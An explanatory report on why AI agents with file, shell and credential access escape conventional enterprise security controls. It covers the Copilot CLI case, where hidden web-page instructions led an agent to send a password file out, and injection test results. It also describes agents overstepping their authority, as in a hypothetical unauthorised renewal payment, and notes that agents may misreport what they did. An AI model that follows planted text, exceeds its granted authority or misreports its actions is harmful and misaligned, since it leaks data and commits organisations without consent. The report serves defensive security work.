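# Why AI agents with access to files, shells and credentials create security exposure that enterprise controls were not designed for

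## What an AI agent with system access is, and what company security assumes

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by repeatedly choosing and using tools. On its own, a language model only takes in and produces text. It becomes an agent when other software carries out part of that text, such as by opening a file, running a program or sending an email. Companies use agents to write and test code, administer computers, process invoices and draft replies to customers, all of which require access to the systems where the work happens.

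Companies already control access to those systems, using measures they developed for employees and ordinary software. An agent may have the same access as an employee and works at the speed of software, but nobody has written down in advance the steps it will take. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six government cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom say that agents differ from earlier language-model systems because they work autonomously towards underspecified objectives and make long-term plans. Some can also start further agents to handle parts of a task. One of the agencies' examples is the goal "minimise downtime for this server", which specifies a result but leaves the steps open.

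### The agent loop

Every agent has two parts, a model and a harness. The harness is the software that connects the model to its instructions, tools and execution environment, and carries out the actions the model requests. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, *How Claude Code works*, describes Claude Code as the harness and the Claude models as the models inside it.

The model and the harness work in a cycle, which Bolin (2026) describes in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user types a task, such as adding an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The harness combines the task with standing instructions, a list of available tools and a description of the working environment, and sends it all to the model as one prompt. The model returns either a final message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request for the harness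 to execute. In Bolin's example, the tool call specifies the shell tool, the command that prints the README, and the folder to run it in. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back to the model. With the README now in its input, the model can return another tool call, perhaps to edit the file. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call, and control goes back to the user.

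A single request can set off many of these cycles. In Anthropic's example, an agent told to "fix the failing tests" might run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. The user asked for none of these steps individually. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a study of how coding agents handle files, notes that a session may run to hundreds of iterations.

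Three features of the loop matter for security. First, the model can change files only through the harness or a program that the harness started, so anyone who wants to stop a harmful action has to do so in the harness or at some point beyond it. Second, the output of each tool call enters the same prompt as the user's request. Codex labels each item in the prompt with a role that indicates how much weight the item should carry, but the contents of a file can still alter what the model requests next, as they must for the loop to be useful. Third, the prompt has a maximum length. When a session approaches it, Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary, and Anthropic warns that this may lose detailed instructions from early in the session, which could include a restriction that the user typed at the start.

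### What each kind of access gives the agent

An agent with file access can read and change the documents, programs and data that a task involves. A harness usually implements dedicated tools for this, so it can check each path before opening anything. Claude Code, for instance, starts with access to the folder where the user launched it and its subfolders, and can reach files elsewhere with the user's permission.

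A shell is the text interface through which a user starts programs, and it gives an agent much broader access than file tools do. Anthropic says, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." An agent with a shell can install software, run scripts and contact other machines. It can also read and delete files, so it has a second route to everything the file tools reach. Zhong and colleagues point out that an agent on a user's machine operates with that user's privileges. The operating system lets each command do whatever the account may do, without a specific grant for each file or program. Security engineers call this ambient authority.

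Some of the files an agent can read contain passwords, keys or tokens that grant access to whoever presents them. A developer's laptop may hold a key for logging in to servers, and a project folder may hold the keys that its software uses to call outside services. If its tools and network allow, an agent that reads such a credential can use it to act on the system it gives access to, even though nobody connected the agent to that system.

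Companies also deliberately connect agents to remote services and cloud accounts, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface to outside tools and data. An agent with these connections can search support tickets, send email or alter records. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to a company's financial systems, email and contract repositories, which the company granted "to reduce friction". Mistakes in remote systems are harder to undo. Claude Code saves a copy of a file before editing it so the user can restore it, but Anthropic states that it cannot do the same for actions on databases, deployments and other remote systems. A limit on one tool also may not cover the others. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox, which restricts the files and network destinations a command can reach, applies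 only to Codex's own shell tool, and that tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits.

Permissions can also be riskier in combination. Permission to read customer records and permission to send email may each look modest to the person who approves them, but an agent with both can send the records out of the company.

### On a laptop or at a provider

Where the harness runs affects what an agent can reach and who is responsible for it. Codex is available as a program on the user's computer and as a cloud service.

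On a laptop, the harness runs commands and opens files on the employee's own machine, while the model usually runs in the provider's data centre. *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), OpenAI's guide for security executives, notes that prompts, retrieved material and tool results may all go to the model provider. Text from a file that the agent opens locally can therefore leave the company during normal work. The company controls the laptop, and the only limits on the agent are those the company has set there. Without any, the agent can reach everything the employee's account can reach, including files and secrets unrelated to the task.

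A hosted agent's harness runs on a remote machine operated by the company or a provider. The agent starts with the data and accounts that someone connects to it, rather than with an employee's home folder. If a provider runs the platform, it takes on much of the responsibility for the infrastructure and for keeping customers' data separate. The company still decides who may start the agent, what it may access and which actions need approval. If the platform stores the company's credentials, the provider has to protect them, but the company has to limit what they give access to.

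Many deployments combine the two arrangements. A remote harness may send requests to a connector inside the company's network, and the company remains responsible for that connector even though an outside agent initiates the requests. Neither arrangement isolates an agent by default. OpenAI says that a harness does not inherently provide a sandbox, and that isolation depends on the execution environment and the controls around it.

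### The controls already in place

Most large companies protect their systems with a familiar set of controls. Several appear in *SP 800-171r3*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) requirements for outside organisations that handle sensitive but unclassified government information.

Identity and access management controls who may use which system. NIST requires organisations to specify their authorised users and each account's privileges, and to disable an account when it no longer belongs to anyone or when they discover that its holder poses a significant risk. Least privilege is the principle that an account should have only the access its assigned tasks require. Network boundaries, such as firewalls and gateways, control where information may travel rather than who may read it. Audit logs record what each account did so that investigators can reconstruct events.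 NIST requires a log entry whenever someone executes a privileged function, such as changing a system's configuration.

Data loss prevention consists of strategies and programs that detect and prevent unauthorised use and transmission of sensitive data, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Data Loss Prevention (DLP)*. IBM's *What is endpoint detection and response (EDR)?* describes endpoint detection and response as software that continuously collects data from laptops, servers and other devices, analyses it for signs of known or suspected threats, and can respond automatically. Change approval requires a review before a proposed change reaches the live system. The NIST control in CSF Tools' *CM-3* requires an organisation to review proposed changes, approve or reject them after considering their security and privacy effects, and record the decision.

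### The assumption they share

These controls inspect different things, but they are built on the same assumptions about the principal, the entity a system recognises as making a request. NIST's least-privilege requirement concerns access for "users (or processes acting on behalf of users)". Under these assumptions, a user is a person whom the company has hired and trained and a manager can question, and a process is a program whose possible actions a reviewer can work out by reading its code.

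Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, argue that an agent is neither. An agent may exist only for the length of one task, so requiring a person to register it first will either delay the work or tempt someone to skip registration. Anyone who can call a model provider's interface can create an agent, so a company's list of its agents is likely to be incomplete. An engineer can list every request an ordinary service makes by reading its code, but a model selects an agent's actions at run time and composes the details of each. Oswal and Cadeddu work for a company that develops a product for this purpose, and their paper argues for a design without providing measurements. But the point about run-time choice holds regardless of their product, because in the agent loop the next action depends on the result of the last one. The Australian Signals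 Directorate and its partners add that agents may act differently even on prompts that appear identical.

NIST's wording formally covers agents, since an agent is a process acting on behalf of a user. The six agencies advise companies to manage AI within established security frameworks, because AI systems are IT systems and face many of the same threats, but they also write that governance mechanisms designed for people do not always carry over to agents. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, found a similar view in the comments that a US government centre had gathered on agent security. Commenters widely agreed that the fundamental principles remain relevant but need adapting. So few people propose abandoning the existing controls. Any disagreement is about how much of their past success came from the controls themselves and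 how much from the people and programs they governed.

Companies keep logs and approval rules partly because employees pay fraudulent invoices and programs have bugs. But their security controls still assume that a person with a broad permission will usually notice when a request falls outside the job, and that a program with a broad permission will use only the part its code calls for. In both cases something other than the permission limits what happens, so a company can often accept the risk of granting more access than a task strictly needs.

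### One subscription renewal, three ways

An example in OpenAI's guide distinguishes the permission from whatever else limited how it was used. An employee, a conventional program or an agent could process a company's invoices. An employee compares each invoice with the purchase order and the vendor's record, and decides whether anything looks odd. A program applies fixed validation and payment rules. An agent interprets the invoice and the related correspondence, and chooses which of its tools to use.

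All three can handle an approved invoice. Now suppose the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and the company cannot process invoices without it.

| | Employee | Conventional software | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved invoice | Reviews and submits it | Matches it against the rules and processes it | Interprets it and processes it with approved tools |
| Subscription renewal | Recognises a new commitment and escalates it | Stops, because the action falls outside its rules | May infer that the renewal serves the task, and attempt the payment |
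| What sets the limit | An approval policy tied to the employee's role | Fixed validation rules | Authority limited to the task, and a separate approval step |

The agent's inference is understandable because renewing the subscription would keep the invoices moving, and the payment system may permit both the vendor and the amount. But a renewal is a contract with legal consequences for the company, and nobody gave the agent the task of entering into contracts. OpenAI identifies the mistake as making a commitment the company had not authorised, even though every component allowed the payment.

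The payment system in this story works as designed when it checks the vendor and the amount. Those two checks were enough for employees and for programs with no rule for renewing anything, because neither would have sent this request. An employee would have asked someone first. Once an agent can send it, the system also needs to check whether the payment belongs to the task, a check its designers did not include. Oswal and Cadeddu make the same observation about networks, where a policy that lets an agent reach the payments system does not specify which payments it may make.

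The example is hypothetical, and it assumes a conscientious employee. A hurried clerk might also renew the subscription, and a well-behaved agent might stop and ask. But the company cannot use a job description or the agent's code to predict which the agent will do. Permission to use the payment system was never permission to make every payment the system would accept, but this distinction seldom mattered with employees and conventional programs. Other controls may also depend on who or what is making the request. A company that gives an agent files, a shell, secrets and cloud accounts therefore needs to know which of these assumptions fail, and with what consequences.

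## Why an agent holds more authority than its task needs

An agent on an employee's laptop inherits the employee's access, which nobody chose for the agent's task. A developer who launches an agent for help with one failing test also gives it the other projects on the disk, the saved logins and whatever access that machine has to the company network.

### How an agent inherits an account

When a user starts a program, the operating system labels it with the user's account, and any program that program starts gets the same label. When one of them tries to open a file, the operating system checks the label against the file's permissions and allows or refuses the request. An agent's harness and the shell commands it runs both carry the user's label. The label doesn't record whether a person typed a command or a model generated it, so the operating system treats a folder deletion by the agent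 the same as one by the user.

*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) contrasts local agents with the software libraries that preceded them. A developer who uses a library builds an application around it and decides what privileges the application gets. A local agent is already a finished program, and it runs with the full privileges of whoever launches it.

Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, define ambient authority as authority "that is exercised, but not selected, by its user". They compare it to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens by itself if the right person walks up. A program on a Unix system names the file it wants and presents no credential. The system gives it no way to ask to use only the permissions that belong to its current job.

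Miller and colleagues also explain why systems use accounts. A list of who may use a file has to name its users, and an administrator has to keep the names current. The lists name employees because the set of employees changes slowly, while programs start and stop all day. A company can create a separate account for an agent, which helps, but one account for "the coding agent" would need permissions for every bug it might ever have to fix. Miller and colleagues draw the same distinction for programs in general, between giving a program an account and giving each run of it separate permissions.

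### The compiler that overwrote the bills

Excess permissions matter more when someone other than the employee can influence how the agent uses them. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an early example from about eleven years before, at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, and could name a file to receive its optional debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics about its own use in a file in its home directory, so Tymshare's engineers gave it permission to write files in that directory.

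The company's billing records were in the same directory. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The customer didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did. The operating system checked the compiler's permission, so the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy considers the obvious repairs and finds a problem with each. The compiler could reject output files in other directories, but customers had good reasons to put output there. It could reject files in its own home directory, but somebody with legitimate access might want output there. It could reject the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and an engineer would have to revise the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when written and became wrong later,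 when someone gave the compiler an extra permission for an unrelated purpose.

Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and no way to specify which to use for a given file. Tymshare added a system call for choosing between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two, and file access was not the only kind of authority. Security engineers now use Hardy's title, "The Confused Deputy," for any program that a less privileged party leads into misusing authority the program holds for someone else.

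An agent is in the same position as Hardy's compiler. It holds the employee's authority, and it reads emails, web pages and support tickets written by other people, any of which may contain instructions from someone with no right to give them (prompt injection). The agent is harder to secure in one respect, because its actions aren't fixed in advance. The compiler had two fixed jobs, so a programmer could tell which authority each line of code should use. A model chooses its next action from a prompt that contains both the employee's request and outsiders' text, so there is no line of code where a programmer could specify which authority that action should use.

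### Access lists and capabilities

Tymshare's system protected files much as Unix does, and most company systems still follow the same pattern. Each file or other resource has an access-control list that names the accounts that may use it. Hardy's alternative is the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies one object and authorises its holder to use it. The compiler would hold a capability to the statistics file, and the customer would pass the compiler a second capability for the debugging output.

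| | Access-control list | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Where the permission sits | With the resource, as a list of accounts | With the running program, as a reference to one object |
| What a program presents | The name of the resource | The reference itself |
| What the system checks | Whether the program's account is on the list | Nothing further, since the reference carries the permission |
| A customer picks the billing file | The write succeeds on the compiler's permission | The customer has no reference to the file, so cannot pass one |

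Miller and colleagues argue that access-control lists and capabilities are not equivalent, although textbooks often present them as two ways of recording the same information. In the textbook account, permissions form a grid with a row for each user and a column for each file. An access-control list stores one column, and a list of capabilities stores one row. But with access-control lists, a program can name a file without having been given any right to it for the purpose, and the system then applies whatever right the account happens to have. Capabilities prevent this, and they also let each running program hold its own set of permissions.

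Under this design, an agent would start with only a reference to one project folder and a way to run the tests. It could not open the customer database by name, even if text on a web page led it to try.

Capabilities do not stop an agent from combining permissions it legitimately holds, such as access to customer records and to outgoing mail. Someone also has to decide which references to give the agent at the start, and that requires knowing what the task will need.

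### Subtracting the task from the account

An agent's excess authority is the set of permissions it holds minus the set its task needs. Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug in how one application displays dates. The agent has to read and change that application's code repository, and read the repository of a shared library. The figures below are invented, and they leave out the right to run programs on the laptop.

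| Permission | Account holds | Task needs |
|---|---|---|
| Read a code repository | 40 | 2 |
| Change a code repository | 40 | 1 |
| Log in to a server | 12 | 0 |
| Read or change a production database | 6 | 0 |
| Publish a software package | 1 | 0 |
| Send email as the developer | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **100** | **3** |

The agent needs only three of its 100 permissions, so 97 are excess. That number is only a rough guide to the danger, since the right to change one production database may matter more than the right to read 38 repositories. It can also be too low, because a password stored in one of those repositories would give the agent access to a system that the table doesn't list. Even with only the three permissions it needs, the agent can still break the application.

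The permissions a task needs are hard to list in advance. If an agent fixing a bug finds halfway through that the fault lies in a shared library, it needs an additional permission, which nobody could have listed at the start without having already diagnosed the bug. The person who sets up the agent can either grant more than the task seems to need or expect interruptions. Most people dislike interruptions, so they tend to grant more.

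### Least privilege without a program to read

Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, argue that the problem is more basic than convenience, because agents lack two things that least privilege relies on: a known program with a settled purpose, and a developer who understands that purpose and writes the policy. On an Android phone, an app's developer selects permissions from a fixed set, the user sees the request at installation, and an analyst can read the app's code to check whether it needs them. With an agent, the only statement of purpose is a sentence from the user, which can change a minute later.

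Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a developer who tells a browser agent to comment on GitLab issue 745 that the work is done. GitLab is a service where programmers store code and discuss faults. The right policy lets the agent open issue 745 and write in its comment box, and do nothing else in GitLab or in the developer's browser session. That policy is clear only once the developer has made the request. The developer then asks for a summary of the same issue, which requires only reading. The system could clear the agent's context and work out a new policy, which is secure but discards everything the agent has learned. Or it could keep the context and derive the new policy from a prompt that now contains other people's comments, one of which might have been written to influence the result. They list this as an open research problem.

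A company can't realistically avoid the problem by reviewing in advance everything an agent could do. Sequeira and Iqbal (2026) observe in *Agent-Sentry* that an agent can call its tools in all possible combinations. With 20 tools, there are 20⁵, or 3.2 million, possible sequences of five calls. A reviewer who judged one every second, day and night, would need 37 days. If each tool accepted just ten different inputs, there would be 320 billion sequences, and a shell accepts far more than ten.

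The number of possible tool sequences overstates how hard an agent is to review. An ordinary program with 20 functions could also call them in 3.2 million orders, but reviewers can see in the code which orders occur. A reviewer of an agent can still restrict each tool separately, which takes 20 decisions, but this misses harm that arises from a combination of tools. Sequeira and Iqbal describe an email agent that forwards a message and then deletes it. Both steps are routine, but one after the other they may mean that an attacker has copied the message and removed the trace.

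Their system learns from an agent's past runs which patterns are normal and checks any action that departs from them. On two public test suites, it blocked 94.3% of the prompt injections that would otherwise have succeeded and allowed about 95% of legitimate runs. They designed it for agents with one settled use, such as an email assistant, and exclude general-purpose assistants, whose varied tasks provide much less of a normal pattern to learn.

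### OpenClaw comes to work

The best-known general-purpose agent is OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant released in November 2025. It runs on the user's machine, takes requests through chat applications, and can use files, the shell, email, calendars and web services. Users extend it with skills, which are packages of instructions that may include third-party programs. *Navigating Security Tradeoffs of AI Agents*, by Unit 42, the research group of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, reports that the project, then called Clawdbot, gained over 85,000 stars (public bookmarks) on the code-hosting site GitHub in one week in early 2026. By May it had more than 360,000.

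Researchers quickly documented OpenClaw's weaknesses. Unit 42 lists control interfaces exposed to outsiders, credentials stored as readable text and excessive permissions. Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (February 2026) describes such agents as "showing up fast in enterprise pilots" with limited built-in security controls, and acting with whatever credentials their users assign. TechRadar's *Microsoft says OpenClaw is unsuited to run on standard personal or enterprise workstation* reports Microsoft's warning against running OpenClaw on ordinary work computers.

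According to its security documentation, OpenClaw is designed as a personal assistant with one trusted operator. In May 2026, the documented default for that setup let the agent run commands on the host machine without asking for approval. The documentation describes this as an intentional choice about user experience and states that no setup is "perfectly secure". These decisions are defensible for one person using a spare computer.

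An agent's permissions become riskier when colleagues share the agent. According to the same documentation, if several people can message one agent that has tools, each of them can direct how it uses the same permissions. Separating their conversations protects privacy but does not give each person separate access to the machine. If a finance manager's agent joins a company chat channel, an intern who cannot open the payroll folder can ask the agent, which has access, to open it. The intern uses the agent's access as Hardy's customer used the compiler's, but without needing to know the file's name.

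OpenClaw therefore accepts a company-shared agent only if its users trust one another equally and use it only for business. It advises running the agent on a dedicated machine or container, under its own operating-system account, with no personal logins. These restrictions reduce what the agent inherits. The project has since added an opt-in mode that checks commands against a policy and reviews some of the rest before they run.

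In *OpenClaw Enterprise*, which announced an edition for organisations on 29 September, Lin (2026) wrote that most IT departments ban such agents by default. This is a developer's impression from user feedback, not a survey, but a developer has little reason to exaggerate resistance to the product. The new edition is meant to have hard boundaries between trusted and untrusted work and fine-grained permissions. It had not reached version 1.0, and Lin considered it suitable for internal pilots.

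Red Hat and OpenAI were already running such pilots, and OpenAI's agents had full access to codebases. Lin quotes an OpenAI engineer who justifies this access by explaining that when a colleague reports that streaming "seems glitchy", the agent can trace the fault, write a fix and merge it. Nobody could have said beforehand which repositories or logs that complaint would involve. The agent is useful here because it has broad access, which reviewers applying least privilege would try to remove.

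### No walls inside the agent

An agent's broad access would be easier to tolerate if barriers inside the agent kept a fault in one part from using the permissions of the rest. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, looked for such barriers by comparing agents with operating systems. The model corresponds to a user, the harness to the kernel (the core of an operating system, which controls all access to the machine), tools to the requests that programs make of the kernel, and the prompt to memory. An operating system has to stay secure even when a user falls for a phishing email, and Pirch and colleagues think a harness should likewise stay secure when someone has deceived the model.

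One study examined four agents: OpenClaw; IronClaw, which puts security first; Nanobot, which keeps its code small; and NemoClaw, which wraps an existing agent in a protective environment. All four put trusted and untrusted data into a shared prompt. An operating system isolates each program's memory, but in these agents one tool's output can directly affect the next tool call. All four also enforce their file restrictions at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming text. In many agents of this family, the model, tools, memory and file access share one trust domain, with no enforced boundary between them. Security rules may exist only as written instructions to the model, which later text can override.

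The four were not equally exposed. IronClaw runs its tools in a restricted environment, except those it accesses through an MCP server. NemoClaw confines the whole agent, limits which paths it can access and gives it no direct access to credentials, though someone can still replace a trusted tool with an untrustworthy one. Pirch and colleagues conclude that established operating-system techniques could mitigate many of the weaknesses, for instance by giving each tool call a fresh context with only the data it needs. They left out coding agents such as Claude Code, which they regard as more tightly controlled, so their results may not apply to those products.

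A desktop operating system protects users from one another, but it mostly lets a user's own programs use that user's files. Copying its defences into the harness helps only if the harness, or a separate account or machine, adds the missing boundary between an employee and the employee's software.

Zhang and colleagues studied the source code of the same layer, which they call the runtime. It includes the parts of the harness that build prompts, interpret the model's output, start tools, load skills and check permissions. Every part runs with the full privileges of the agent, so an ordinary programming error, such as a missing check in the code that loads a skill, can expose the shell, the user's files and the stored passwords.

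To study such errors, they collected all 602 security advisories that the OpenClaw project published between 31 January and 15 May 2026. They dropped 130 whose fixes they could not trace and 26 with no code their tools could scan, leaving 446. Of these, 12 were critical, 134 high, 250 medium and 50 low in severity. The most common weakness was authorisation bypass (77 cases), where someone gets past a check on what they may do. Another 31 flaws let a request reach files outside the intended folder, and 30 let an outsider's input become part of a command.

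The researchers then wrote detection rules for two code-scanning tools, Semgrep and CodeQL, using only the 229 advisories from before 1 April. They tested the rules on the 217 later ones.

| Scanner | Advisories detected with standard rules | With the added agent rules |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 21.7% | 66.8% |
| CodeQL | 13.8% | 75.1% |

The low scores in the first column mean that a company that scans an agent with its usual tools and finds little may have missed real problems. The second column somewhat overstates how well the new rules work, because an advisory counted as detected if a scanner flagged anything in a file that the fix had changed. A manual check of 50 warnings on OpenClaw's current code found 6 real problems, a precision of 12%, so a security team would spend most of its time on false alarms.

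The audit covers one heavily scrutinised project, OpenClaw. Its 446 advisories cover only flaws that people found and disclosed, and an agent with fewer advisories may have had fewer people examining its code. OpenClaw's maintainers say they have received up to fifteen reports a day, some about behaviour they considered normal. The count therefore cannot be used to rank OpenClaw against other agents. It does show that flaws in this layer are numerous, and the shared privileges explain why each can be serious.

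### Employees hold excess access too

A sceptic may reply that these problems are not unique to agents, and that if companies could tolerate excess permissions before, they can tolerate them now. The developer in the example had the same 97 unneeded permissions before the agent was introduced, and companies have lived with such accounts for decades. People also misread instructions and fall for fraudulent emails.

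Excess access is less dangerous with employees partly because most never use it and often do not know they have it. They have no reason to find out which servers a forgotten key opens. They also know unwritten things about the job, such as which database the company must not lose. They can ask when a request looks odd, as the employee in the subscription example would, and anyone tempted to misuse their access risks losing their salary and reputation, and possibly getting a criminal record. None of these restraints is part of the permission system, and an agent does not acquire them by running under the employee's account.

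Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and stay within the task, which gives an agent some restraint of its own. But Christodorescu and colleagues point out that this training provides a statistical guarantee. If a safeguard works 99% of the time, an attacker can keep searching for the 1% of cases where it fails.

Because agents act faster than employees, they can overstep more often, even without an attacker. Suppose, for illustration, that an employee and an agent both overstep once in every thousand actions. An employee who takes 20 consequential actions a day will overstep about once in 50 working days, while an agent that makes 2,000 comparable tool calls a day will overstep about twice a day. The company therefore has a new problem even if the agent is as careful as the employee. Colleagues are also less likely to notice when an agent oversteps. Unit 42 warns that because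 companies trust their agents internally, suspicious behaviour may be missed until something breaks, and it recommends treating agents as potentially rogue employees or contractors.

Excess permissions were a risk before agents existed. A thief who steals a developer's password gets every permission the developer has, so removing the unused ones would help with or without an agent. Removing them should be easier for agents. An employee who had to request each file separately would get little done, whereas a company can start an agent with almost no access and grant it permissions that last for one task.

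## How outside text and extensions steer the agent

The web pages, emails and support tickets that an agent reads go into the same prompt as the employee's request, as do the instructions in any extension the employee installs. Whoever wrote that text can influence what the agent does next, even without an account at the company, which makes the agent's excess permissions a greater risk.

### Instructions and data in one stream

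A language model receives its whole prompt as one sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text. The role labels that a harness such as Codex attaches are also tokens in that sequence, and they affect the model's behavior only because of how it was trained.

Databases have a similar-looking problem called SQL injection. Programs send commands to most databases in a language called SQL. A carelessly written program builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed into a form, such as a surname. A visitor who types a piece of SQL instead can change what the command does, for example by making it return every customer's record. The fix is a parameterised query, in which the program sends the database a command with a blank where the surname belongs and supplies the surname separately. The database determines the command's structure without using the surname, so it can only treat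 whatever the visitor typed as a value to look up.

Developers can't apply this fix to a model, because a model processes the user's request and a README file together rather than parsing the request first and then inserting the file as a value.

An agent also can't tell from wording alone whether to follow an instruction. Suppose a project's README tells readers to install a certain library before running the tests. A developer who asked the agent to fix the tests probably wants it to install the library, but the same sentence on an unfamiliar web page might come from an attacker. Whether the agent should act on it depends on who wrote it and what the developer authorised. The problem is easier for a database program because a surname is never supposed to be a command, so the program can treat it as data whoever enters it.

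*LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) calls the failure to separate instructions from content "instruction boundary collapse". The survey lists it as one of six basic weaknesses in how developers build agents, and as the main mechanism behind prompt injection through outside content.

The software developer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in September 2022, by analogy with SQL injection. Users had shown that typing new instructions could make applications built on OpenAI's GPT-3 abandon their developers' instructions. Most of those applications could only produce text, so the results were usually embarrassing rather than harmful. An agent manipulated in the same way can also make harmful tool calls. Attackers also don't need to use the agent themselves. They can leave instructions in material that it will read while working for someone else, which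 is called indirect prompt injection.

### How often injection succeeds

Models often ignore planted instructions because developers train them to. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, November 2026) measured how often attacks succeed in realistic applications. It used ten open-source applications that other people had written and kept their workflows and permissions, whereas many earlier tests used environments that researchers had designed for the purpose. The applications included a coding agent, an email assistant, an online shop, a banking assistant and an agent that operates Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines.

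They then wrote 46 scenarios, each with a security policy, a specific violation for the attacker to bring about, and a limited role for the attacker. In one, a shop's customer asks an agent to look through product reviews and summarise recent orders. The attacker, a seller who can post a review but can't see the orders, tries to get the agent to email them out.

Four automated red-teaming services, which generate attacks to find weaknesses, each attempted every scenario three times, for a total of 552 runs. A separate program checked the application's records after each run, because an agent may report that it has disclosed something when it has not. PyRIT, Dreadnode and Promptfoo each succeeded in 35 of 138 runs (25.4%), and DeepTeam succeeded in 29 (21.0%).

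These figures rate the attack services, not the chance that a leading agent will fall for an attack. The agents ran on two small models from 2025, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and the strongest current models may well resist more of these attacks. But the services were limited to ten messages when they addressed an agent directly, and to one piece of planted text when they did not. A determined person might do better, and Zhou and colleagues caution that a failed attack does not show that the agent is secure.

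The average also conceals a sharp split between scenarios.

| Result over 12 runs | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Every run succeeded | 7 |
| Some runs succeeded | 11 |
| No run succeeded | 28 |

None of the services succeeded in any of the 14 scenarios for the banking, smart-home and Kubernetes applications, but three of the six scenarios for the team-collaboration application succeeded every time. A company would learn little about its own agent's exposure from the overall success rate of about 24%, and would have to test the agent with the company's own tools and data.

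### Low rates and many attempts

Even if a better model brings the success rate down to 1%, an attacker can usually try more than once. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
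| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |

An attacker can try to steer an agent that reads a company's inbox by sending it an email, which costs almost nothing. In GreyZone, the average run took from about one minute to two and a quarter minutes, depending on the service. At two minutes each, a thousand runs in a row would take less than a day and a half.

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that the result of one attempt does not change the odds of the next. GreyZone's own results don't fit these assumptions. Across all four services, 134 of the 552 runs (24.3%) succeeded. If each run had independently had that chance, about 44 of the 46 scenarios would have had at least one success in twelve runs, but only 18 did. In seven scenarios, all twelve runs succeeded, which would be practically impossible if the assumptions held.

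An agent that resists an attack for a stable reason may keep resisting it, in which case the table overstates the danger of repeated attempts. An attacker who changes approach after each failure can overcome some of that resistance. The formula still shows that a developer's report of a 1% attack success rate means little unless the reader knows how many attempts the attacker had.

Independence also matters when a company runs many agents. Suppose 500 employees' agents all read the same malicious page, and each has a 1% chance of following its instructions. If the chances are independent, it is 99.3% likely that at least one agent will follow them. If all 500 use the same model with the same settings, they might instead all behave the same way, with a 1% chance that all 500 are compromised at once. The average number of compromised agents is five in both cases, but the company would face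 frequent small incidents in the first and a rare incident affecting everybody in the second.

### The Copilot CLI disclosure

In October 2026, the security company Adversa AI disclosed a case involving GitHub's Copilot CLI, a coding agent that developers run from the command line. The result depended heavily on the model. *Your AI coding agent can read everything you can* (Heaton, 2026) describes the test. The agent ran with the developer's own access, so it could open a project file that held production passwords and keys, and it could reach the internet. It was in autopilot mode, carrying out steps without stopping to ask.

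Adversa asked the agent to read a web page that contained hidden instructions. Twenty-eight seconds later, the contents of the password file arrived on the attacker's server. Nothing on the screen showed that a file had left the machine.

One model carried out the attack in 50% of attempts, and two others refused it. Copilot CLI's "Auto" setting selects the model, and Adversa says the user can't see which one is in use. A security team could therefore test the agent and see it refuse the attack, and the next day it could carry out the attack for a colleague using the same product, page and permissions.

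GitHub declined to treat the report as a vulnerability, telling *The Register* that the user had chosen to point the agent at untrusted content. This argument has some merit. GitHub's documentation says that all of Copilot CLI's actions require explicit permission prompts, and a developer who turns on autopilot gives up those prompts. The problem also wasn't a specific coding error, such as a missing password check. Any agent that can read a secret, read a web page and contact a server has the same exposure to some degree.

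But agreeing to have a page read does not mean agreeing to send a password file to a stranger, and the developer could not have inspected hidden instructions. GitHub has also fixed prompt-injection weaknesses where the user made much the same choice. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* describes several exploits that the company has addressed in the agent mode of Copilot Chat, a related product. In the article's example, a user asks about a public issue or pull request that contains malicious instructions. Perhaps GitHub distinguishes a specific gap in the harness, which its engineers can close, from a model that follows the wrong text. That distinction would make sense to an engineer, but the developer would lose the same file in either case.

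Much of companies' defence against software flaws consists of tracking suppliers' advisories and installing the fixes, but this classification means there is no fix to install. Heaton concludes that the supplier has left it to the customer to control both what the agent reads and what it can access while reading.

### The lethal trifecta

In that test, Copilot CLI had access to private data, exposure to content from outsiders, and a way to send data out, each of which is common in a coding agent. Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in June 2025. An attacker can trick an agent that has all three into collecting private data and sending it to them. If any one is missing, this kind of theft can't happen, even if the model is fooled.

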